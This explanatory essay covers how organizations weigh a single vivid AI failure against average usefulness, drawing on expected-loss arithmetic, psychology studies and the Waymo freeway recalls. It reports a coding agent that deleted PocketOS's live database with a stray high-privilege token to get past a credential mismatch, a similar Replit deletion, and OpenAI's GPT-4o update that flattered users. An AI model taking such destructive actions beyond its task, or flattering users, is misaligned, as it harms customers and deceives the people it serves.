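# How organizations should weigh a single vivid AI failure against data on overall usefulness

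## What does an organization have to decide after an AI tool fails?

Many organizations that give AI tools large volumes of routine work eventually have an incident, in which the tool causes harm or does something its operator had ruled out. Some incidents are easy to picture and recall, even when they are rare. After such a vivid failure, the organization must decide what to do with the tool, often while its aggregate data (results over many uses, such as time saved or accuracy) show an average benefit.

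In a hypothetical case, a company gives 100,000 administrative tasks in a year to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks using other software. Each task is worth $4 more to the company than when staff did it. During one task, the agent deletes customer records, which costs the company $150,000.

The company can keep the tool as it is, restrict it, suspend it or withdraw it. Restricting it means continuing to use it with a narrower scope, fewer permissions or added human review. Suspending it means stopping its use until a set date, or until the company's engineers have met a set condition such as finding the cause. Withdrawing it means ending its use with no date for a return, although in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission online edition), withdrawal means keeping a system off the market, and taking one out of service is a recall. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023),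 part of a voluntary framework from the US standards institute, lists four responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting it. Keeping the tool accepts the risk, restricting it mitigates the risk and withdrawing it avoids the risk. Transferring the risk, by insurance or by contract, changes who pays for a deletion but doesn't make one less likely.

A failure much like the records example happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that a coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the live system when it found a mismatch in its login credentials. To get past the problem, the agent deleted a storage volume that held the live database. The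 deletion took about nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway, which hosted the data, then restored it. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, called for confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete alone, and also told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day. Leib gives no figures for what the agent had saved PocketOS before the deletion, so the arithmetic has to come from the invented case.

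### The quantities and the first calculation

| Term | Meaning | In the records example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The number of uses, hours or miles in which a failure could have occurred | 100,000 tasks |
| Failure rate | Failures divided by exposure | 1 per 100,000 tasks |
| Severity | The cost of a failure when it happens | $150,000 |
| Baseline | What would have happened without the tool, including the errors of the people or software it replaced | Staff doing the same tasks |
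| Expected loss | The probability of a failure multiplied by its average cost | $1.50 per task |

The AI Act's definition of risk likewise combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Neither that definition nor the expected loss includes benefits. An expected loss of $1.50 per task outweighs a gain of $1 per task but not a gain of $4, and the size of the gain depends on the baseline used to measure it. NIST asks organizations to consider viable alternatives without AI when they decide how to manage a risk.

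The $4 saved per task must already account for the old method's errors. Suppose the staff cost $9 a task in wages and an average of $1 in mistakes, such as misfiled records, wrong refunds and occasional deletions, while the agent costs $5.50 a task to run and supervise and $0.50 in small errors. The old method then costs $10 and the agent $6, a difference of $4. An analyst who left out the staff's mistakes would get $3, and would count the agent's deletion but none of the staff's. An analyst could also count the staff's mistakes twice, by including them in the $4 and then subtracting them again from the $150,000. The agent's own large deletion is not included in the $4 because the calculation deducts it separately.

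Over the year the tool brings in 100,000 × $4 = $400,000. The deletion takes away $150,000, which leaves a net gain of $250,000, or $2.50 a task. The tool breaks even where the losses equal the gain:

$400,000 ÷ $150,000 ≈ 2.7 deletions per 100,000 tasks

That is one deletion per 37,500 tasks. The company would still be $100,000 ahead after a year with two deletions, but $50,000 behind after a year with three.

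### Why the sum does not settle the matter

On these numbers, the company should keep the tool. But the estimated failure rate comes from a single event, and one deletion in 100,000 tasks is compatible with a true rate above or below 2.7 per 100,000. The estimated severity comes from the same event, and the next loss may be far larger.

Even the harm from a failure that has already happened can be hard to determine at first. Crane initially wrote that three months of reservations were gone. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, lists the loss of reservations and customer records among the harms. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his staff had restored the backups 30 minutes after contacting Crane. They could do so because Railway keeps separate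 copies offsite in case of fire or hardware failure. Without those copies, the same behavior by the agent would have done PocketOS much more harm.

The sum also doesn't show whether the cause is still there. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion. The agent found an access token, a stored credential, on the user's machine. The token had the widest of the four levels of access that Railway offers, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the narrower choices obvious. The agent used the token to send a delete command to Railway's programming interface, which ran it immediately. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has an interest in how people apportion the blame, but its account is easier to believe because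 it places a good part of the cause in Railway's own product.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to delete commands sent through its API, so a failure rate measured before that change probably overstates the danger to its customers now. A company whose host still deletes data immediately, and whose staff leave powerful tokens where an agent can find them, faces the same conditions as PocketOS did, even if its own failure rate has been low so far.

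The result also depends on which tasks the figures cover. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 100,000 tasks gave the agent permission to delete anything, and that the other 99,000 were address changes and similar updates. The deletion could have occurred only in those 1,000 tasks, so the observed rate for this kind of failure is one in 1,000. At $4 each, those tasks brought in $4,000, against a loss of $150,000. The other 99,000 brought in $396,000 with no possibility of a deletion. The annual total of $250,000 is correct, but it doesn't show that the tool lost $146,000 on the tasks where it could delete things.

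### Two mistakes, and who pays for them

The company might drop a useful tool. If the true rate is one deletion per 100,000 tasks, withdrawing the tool costs the company $250,000 a year, or more if a cheap repair would have prevented further deletions. The company bears most of this loss, but its customers bear some of it because they go back to dealing with the staff's mistakes. No single event or bill marks the loss.

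The company could instead keep a dangerous tool. At a true rate of five deletions per 100,000 tasks, it would lose $350,000 a year, and outsiders would bear much more of the harm. When the PocketOS database disappeared, the rental businesses that depended on it temporarily lost access to their customer records and bookings (Euronews, 2026), although they had not given a coding agent free access to the system.

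The $150,000 may not include losses of that kind. If it covers only the company's own costs, and customers lose another $150,000 in total, the full cost of a deletion is $300,000. The net gain to the company and its customers then falls to $100,000, and the break-even point falls from 2.7 deletions per 100,000 tasks to about 1.3. A company that ignores its customers' losses will therefore tolerate twice the failure rate it would accept if it had to pay for them. NIST recommends documenting the remaining risks to end users and to those who later acquire the system, which at least makes decision-makers aware of such losses.

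The company may have trouble passing its own share back to the developer. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites a study in which only 17% of contracts for AI products contained a warranty that the product would perform as its documentation describes, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary subscription software. The EU's new product liability directive extends liability for defective products to software. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). But only natural persons have a right to compensation, according to a summary by the European Parliament, so companies cannot claim it. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that compensation for destroyed data covers only data in personal use. If an AI agent destroyed a company's records, the company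 would therefore have to rely on its contract or on other law.

### Developer, user organization and regulator

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that OpenAI builds on its model GPT-5 for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer (the organization that puts the tool to use), and the insurer's customers are the users. The AI Act also distinguishes the developer, which it calls the "provider", from the deployer. More companies can be involved. In the PocketOS case, one company made the model, another made the agent, a third provided the hosting service, and PocketOS used all three.

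Unlike the others, a user organization knows what it asked the agent to do, which permissions it granted, what the loss cost and how well the old method worked. It can revoke a permission or stop using the tool within minutes. But it sees only its own 100,000 tasks. If ten other companies had suffered the same deletion, the developer might well know, but the user organization would probably learn of it only from the press.

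The developer can compare failures across customers when they appear in its logs or in complaints, and it can change the product for every customer at once. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and by working on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot touch live code. No single customer could have made those changes. But a developer seldom knows how much harm a deletion did to the customer or what mistakes the customer's staff made before they had the tool, so it cannot work out the customer's break-even point. NIST treats this as a general difficulty, observing that people in charge of one part of an AI system often cannot fully see or control the rest.

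Public records provide little of the missing data. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection, holds more than 1,200 incidents, but Hoffmann warns that it relies on journalism and so overrepresents attention-grabbing cases. A list of incidents also can't provide a failure rate, because it doesn't count the uses in which nothing went wrong.

A regulator can collect reports from many companies and compel them to act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious-incident reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. Under the Act, serious incidents are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that finds a risky system in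 breach of the Act can require the responsible company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act adequately, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. In July 2026, the European Union also gave the AI Office, its central AI supervisor, the power to order companies it supervises to give it access to their systems and to retain data. These new powers mainly apply to developers that build both a model and the product on top of it, and to very large online platforms and search engines.

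The law will also limit what an organization can decide about systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor these systems and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer or distributor and the authority, and suspend use, even if the system helps on average.

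These obligations do not apply yet, because the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. They will also not cover many ordinary business tools. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarizes the stand-alone category as uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that updates customer records for a private company would usually fall outside that category, and the company would still decide for itself whether to keep, restrict, suspend or withdraw the agent.

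## Why does one vivid failure sway people too much, or too little?

The people who make that decision rarely review all 100,000 tasks. In the records example, the managers vividly remember the deletion, the customers who called and the week they spent on repairs, but not the 99,999 tasks in which no records disappeared. One memorable event can therefore sway their judgment too much. But psychologists have also found conditions in which people barely react to a run of failures, so an organization that guards only against overreaction may keep trusting a tool that is often wrong.

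### Easy recall and publicity

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named this shortcut the availability heuristic in 1973, noted that it usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. In one of their experiments, participants heard a list of 39 names. Some lists contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others contained 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants tried to recall the names, and on average remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous ones but only 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

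A manager who estimates from memory how often an AI agent destroys data can easily recall one detailed example, the deletion. The old method's errors are harder to remember, because misfiled records and wrong refunds did a little damage at a time over many years. As a result, the agent's failure rate seems higher than it is, and the old method seems better than it was.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), described how publicity amplifies the effect. When someone voices alarm about an event, people who know little about the risk take the alarm as evidence and repeat it, which brings the event to mind for more people. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem indifferent to the victims. With each repetition the danger seems more likely, although nobody has learned anything new about how often it occurs. Kuran and Sunstein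 called this an availability cascade, and added that some activists, journalists and officials understand it well enough to start one deliberately.

A smaller cascade can happen inside a company. Suppose the sales manager hears about the deletion from the IT department and tells the finance manager, and all three raise it at the next executive meeting. The executives hear three warnings about one event. Press coverage adds cases from other companies, such as PocketOS, but leaves out the companies whose agents deleted nothing. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that a cascade can draw attention to a real danger that officials have neglected. To tell whether it has, the executives need evidence independent of the original report, such as a second deletion or a test in which engineers reproduce the first.

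### What people do after they see an algorithm err

Availability helps explain why a memorable failure seems more frequent than it is, but not why people might forgive a colleague for a mistake that makes them give up on a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied that difference in *Algorithm Aversion*, using five experiments with more than 2,300 people. In three experiments, participants used real application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kinds of data.

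In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Before the main task, one group saw how accurate a human forecaster had been in 10 or 15 practice forecasts, one saw how accurate the model had been, one saw both, and one saw neither. In the remaining experiment, everyone saw both. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus. In the first experiment, they made this choice for ten forecasts, each of which earned $1 if it fell within five percentiles of the student's true position. The human forecaster was the participant, except in the last experiment, where it was someone who had taken part earlier.

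The model was the better bet in every group, since human forecasts missed by 15–29% more than the model's in the student task and by 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet in all four experiments that compared the groups, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the human. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model outperform the human. Even they tended to avoid the model, although in one of the smaller experiments the result for this subgroup could have been due to chance.

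In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, seeing the model's results made participants less likely to bet on it, even if they expected it to be exactly right more often than they would be. Among participants who expected this, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen its results, and 55% if they had. The drop is modest, but this group had an unusually good reason to bet on the model.

The same experiment suggests where people went wrong. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Seeing the model's results made expectations more realistic, lowering them to about 15, when the true figure was 6. But estimates of the model's average miss became less accurate, rising from 5.1 places among people who had seen no results to 6.5 among those who had seen both sets, when the true figure was about 4.3. Across the five experiments, most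 people who had equal confidence in the model and the human bet on the human. They had correctly learned that the model was fallible but did not hold the human to the same standard. A company makes the same mistake if it withdraws the agent over one deletion without checking how often its staff used to delete records.

Dietvorst and colleagues also noticed that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. They suggest that aversion to an algorithm may be stronger in people whose work it threatens to replace. In many companies, those are the people who report the tool's errors.

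These experiments were short, and participants saw a series of ordinary misses, not one spectacular failure. Dietvorst told Knowledge at Wharton that the team had expected people to use an algorithm more once they knew how good it was, but found the opposite. Massey left open what would happen if people used a tool for three or four months instead of 20 minutes.

The distrust that Dietvorst and colleagues observed seems to depend on seeing the algorithm err. Many writers have cited their work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in that work who had not seen the model err chose it more often than they chose the human. In one of Logg and colleagues' own experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after receiving advice, which was always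 163 pounds. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

A vivid failure may sway people partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from their mistakes, as Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies. They say this assumption is often wrong, but it is at least partly right for an AI agent. A clerk who has deleted a customer's file will probably be careful for years, whereas an agent may start its next task with the same model and permissions unless somebody changes them. Railway's new delay on delete commands made its customers safer even though the agent had learned nothing.

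Custom also affects how harshly people judge a failure. Tariq (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, found that participants judged an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human errors when they had read that humans normally make the decision. This condition applies to an agent that has just taken over work from the staff.

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognize. In one of their four experiments, participants relied less on a predictive model after a blatant mistake than after an equally large mistake that was harder to spot. Another experiment gave the same result for a large language model in a reasoning task. In both, participants avoided a person who had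 made the blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm, which gives reason to doubt that people are simply prejudiced against machines. Deleting a customer database is a blatant mistake, and an employee who did it might well lose access to the database too.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found no clear sign that people punish AI errors more on easy tasks, where errors might seem especially blatant. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to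 chance. The two experiments are compatible because Anthis and colleagues let participants see the result of every attempt, including failures on complex diagrams.

Participants did bid less when the tool had made more errors, but they undervalued a tool with a good record and distinguished too little between good and bad records. The average bid was $0.27 after one error in ten, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about their own skill may have lowered all the bids. Even so, the bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, when the tool's record would have justified a fall of 20.

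### When people keep following a tool that is wrong

An error can change someone's mind only if they find out about it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when nobody points the errors out. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched to its answer.

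The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. The fifth question was one that the student had felt unsure about, and the assistant was right about it roughly half the time. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table leaves out students in that experiment who received only a one-line hint.

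| Students who adopted the assistant's fifth answer | After it was always right | After it was right half the time | After it was always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the answer, saw correct answers along the way | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of the answer, saw no correct answers | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, saw correct answers along the way | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct, saw no correct answers | 38% | not tested | 48% |

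When students didn't have the correct answers, four wrong arguments in a row did not measurably reduce the assistant's influence, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. Students became more cautious when they had the correct answers, but 61% of the unsure ones still followed an assistant that had been wrong all four times. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Students mostly trusted the assistant from the start and lost trust only when they had evidence against it.

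A good record also made the assistant's errors more dangerous. When students knew that it had been right four times, its error led 67% of them to abandon a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. In a fourth experiment, participants again saw the correct answers, and they followed the language model 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

The assistant was instructed to argue as persuasively as it could, unlike an ordinary office tool, so these percentages probably overstate how often staff would accept a wrong answer. But the effect of feedback is likely to carry over to an office. Jones and colleagues observe that people mostly ask such systems about things they don't already know, and often learn the right answer late or never.

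The company in the records example would learn of the deletion within hours, but it might not learn for years that the agent had been entering wrong contract dates. If 2% of the tasks contained such an error, and each error eventually cost $100 to fix, the errors would cost $200,000 a year, which is more than the deletion cost. Nobody would have subtracted this from the $4 gain per task, because nobody would have noticed the errors. The managers might well restrict the agent's power to delete files and think they had solved the problem, while the more expensive errors continued.

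Which mistake is more common seems to depend on the setting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares samples from the United States Military Academy and the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice from an algorithm about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, Qin and colleagues concluded that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. When either condition is missing, they prefer a human. If so, staff may trust an agent to sort invoices but not to handle a customer's complaint, whatever its error rates are. A general opinion that staff trust AI too much, or too little, is therefore a poor guide to how they treat any one tool.

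### Reading about a rare event and living with one

How people learn about a risk also affects how seriously they take it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had 100 students choose between pairs of gambles for real money. Half read the possible outcomes and their exact probabilities. The others saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each one as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making the choice that counted.

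One of the choices resembles the records example. Students could accept a sure loss of 3 points, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The average loss from the gamble is slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Among students who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. People tend to choose as if a rare event were more likely than it is when they read about it, and less likely than it is when they learn from experience.

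Small samples account for much of this. A typical student pressed the two buttons only about 15 times in total before each choice. Averaged across the choices, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. In the choice between losses, all 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also influenced choices more than early ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted the final choice 75% of the time, and the first half 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so it has little influence even on someone who has seen it.

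A team that uses the agent every day is in the same position as the students who pressed buttons. If the true rate is five deletions per 100,000 tasks, well above the break-even point, the team still has about a 61% chance of completing its first 10,000 tasks without a deletion. If that happens, its members will have watched the agent work for more than a month, and they may sincerely report that it is safe.

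The board, by contrast, reads about the deletion in an incident report. It has no memory of the 10,000 uneventful tasks, and the report probably describes the failure in detail but gives the number of tasks only a line, if it mentions it at all. The comparison with the experiment is imperfect, because Hertwig and colleagues told their readers the exact probabilities and counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare. A board that doesn't know how many tasks were run has even less to keep it from overreacting. It may call for withdrawal while the team calls for business as usual, and each side may think the other is being unreasonable, though neither view reflects a good estimate of the failure rate.

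Soon after a deletion, the team that spent a week restoring records may give the failure too much weight because it is their most recent experience with the agent. Before the deletion, their recent experience favored the agent. The effect of the failure should fade after a few quiet months, even if nobody has fixed the cause. An organization that waits for feelings to settle before it decides may therefore decide when its staff have become too relaxed again.

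Near misses can make staff even more relaxed. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, and the mission survived only because the spacecraft happened to be aligned with the sun. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. The manager made identical decisions in all three, but participants rated him or her about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and much lower after the failure. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew of earlier near misses made riskier choices because the danger felt smaller.

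Suppose the agent tries to delete the customer records, but the command fails because the database happens to be offline for maintenance. The team may conclude that nothing happened, even though the same command would have cost $150,000 on another evening. If a permission setting blocks the command instead, the team has more reason for confidence, because the setting will still be there the next day. But it has also learned that the agent will try to delete records and that only one setting prevents the loss. A company can learn from either event only if someone records it as a near miss.

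### When a strong reaction is reasonable

A board's alarm at a single failure may be reasonable even when the average result is good. Paul Slovic, in *Perception of Risk* (1987), argued that the direct harm of an accident is a poor measure of how much attention it deserves. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little wider concern, because people understand railways and know roughly how often trains crash. A small accident in a poorly understood system, such as a nuclear reactor, may cause much greater concern, because people take it as a warning of further and worse accidents. Slovic called an accident's value as a warning its signal potential. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer, but it led to stricter regulation, stronger public opposition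 and enormous costs for the whole nuclear industry.

Slovic's argument explains why a strong reaction can make sense, but it doesn't show that every strong reaction does. An event has signal potential if people perceive it as a warning, and they can be wrong. An availability cascade can also make an ordinary accident look like a warning just because so many people are talking about it. The company needs to know whether the failure revealed something that a well-informed engineer didn't already know.

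In the forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing the model make errors mostly gave participants no good reason to abandon it. The model was a fixed formula, its errors were of a kind that any forecaster makes, and many participants could compare them directly with a human's. Participants who abandoned the model after seeing those errors lost money.

The PocketOS deletion showed that a coding agent might use a stray credential to delete live data. The conditions for that could have been present in thousands of earlier tasks that ended well. A company with a similar setup had good reason to act immediately, even if its own agent had never deleted anything and its figures showed a good average gain.

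The company in the records example can apply the same test. If its engineers had assumed that the agent could not reach the delete command, the deletion proves they were wrong about every task in which the agent had the same access, and the board is right to be more alarmed than it would be by the $150,000 alone. If they already knew about the access and had budgeted for one deletion a year, they learn very little from the deletion, even if many customers complained.

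## What can data on overall usefulness leave out?

The $4 gain per task in the records example is an average that depends on which tasks the company counted, which results it measured, which version of the agent was running and which customers the agent dealt with. If a failure involves a task, result, version or customer that the data left out, the average is weak evidence about that failure, however many tasks it covers.

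### Uses the data did not cover

Few AI products have better aggregate data than Waymo, the robotaxi service owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, most of them in and around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo compares its number of crashes with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

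| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |

In the most serious category, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

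The comparison is careful. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault, and weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Roughly 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for those crashes to account for them. It doesn't make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are in those two rows. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its method has appeared in peer-reviewed papers.

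However, the human crash figures exclude freeways. Waymo first carried passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), and the company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

The results for city streets may not apply to freeways. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. Those three types account for about 63% of all the injury crashes avoided, and they rarely happen on freeways. For front-to-rear collisions, which do happen on freeways, the reduction was 48%. These figures don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people on freeways, but applying the 82% or the 95% to freeways would be a guess.

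In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars noticed and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

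Waymo again restricted freeway driving, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Because Waymo owns all its cars, it carried out the recall by installing new software on them between 16 and 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also got better at tracking planned roadworks and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, although Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

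It happened again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's next recall filing lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) describes the two that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video of it spread widely on social media. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that three more cars entered coned-off lanes three days later.

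On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. The company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, but kept testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The California DMV called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people and machinery were at work. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that this had continued despite corrective actions and earlier restrictions. Waymo replied that these entries had caused no collisions or injuries, that its recalls were standard steps in refining the technology, and that its data confirmed it makes roads safer.

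Waymo is probably right about its record on city streets, but the DMV's complaint is about freeways. The DMV counted incidents rather than calculating a rate per freeway mile, and human drivers also stray into roadworks, so the count can't show that Waymo's cars do it more often. But the DMV relied mainly on the fact that Waymo's cars did much the same thing again after the company had diagnosed the problem, announced a remedy and returned to the freeways. That is good evidence that the remedy was inadequate, however often human drivers make the same mistake.

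The ban also left in place Waymo's service on city streets, which the data did support. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week there, according to Sataua. If its cars turn out to be safer than human drivers on freeways too, the ban will have led to some crashes that they would have avoided, but nobody can yet estimate how many.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall related to closed freeway lanes. Rivers counts 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole fleet. As of 30 November, Waymo had not finished the permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. California's ban has no end date and lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work, which is harder than showing that it has made them.

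A company can give an AI agent a new task without noticing that its data doesn't cover that task. Suppose a company tries an agent on address changes for six months, likes the results, and then lets the agent merge duplicate customer accounts. The six months of data include no merges, and a bad merge can destroy a customer's history. But the gap is easy to miss because the agent, the staff and the monthly report stay the same.

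### Outcomes nobody measured

Even if Waymo's comparison had included freeways, the 24 or so construction-zone entries would not have changed the crash rate, because they caused no collisions. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries from the 13 entries in April and May, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports the same of the closed-lane events behind the November recall.

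Waymo includes a crash in its comparison with human drivers only if something touched its car. This is reasonable, because the human figures come from police records, which leave out vehicles that nothing touched, and a fair comparison needs the same definition for both. But the rule also excludes any crash that a Waymo car contributed to without contact, for example by making another driver swerve into a barrier.

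The comparison also classifies each crash by its worst injury, so a crash that seriously injured five road workers would count the same as one that seriously injured a single driver. This may make little difference on city streets, but it could hide much of the harm in a construction zone, where a crew works close together on foot.

Illegally passing a school bus doesn't count as a crash either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo updated the software. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining came after Waymo said it had installed the update. Hundreds of millions of miles with few injuries suggest that such violations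 seldom hurt anyone, but they don't show how often the violations happen. A parent deciding whether to let a child cross in front of a Waymo car would want to know that too.

In other cases, the organization measures the wrong thing and gets a good score. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the company published on 2 May, describes what went wrong.

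Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, and gave the update to a small share of users to compare their reactions with those of people who still had the old version. The automated results looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers also talked to the model, and several said its behavior felt slightly off. They complained about its tone and style but did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a vague objection against favorable numbers. It released the update because of the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

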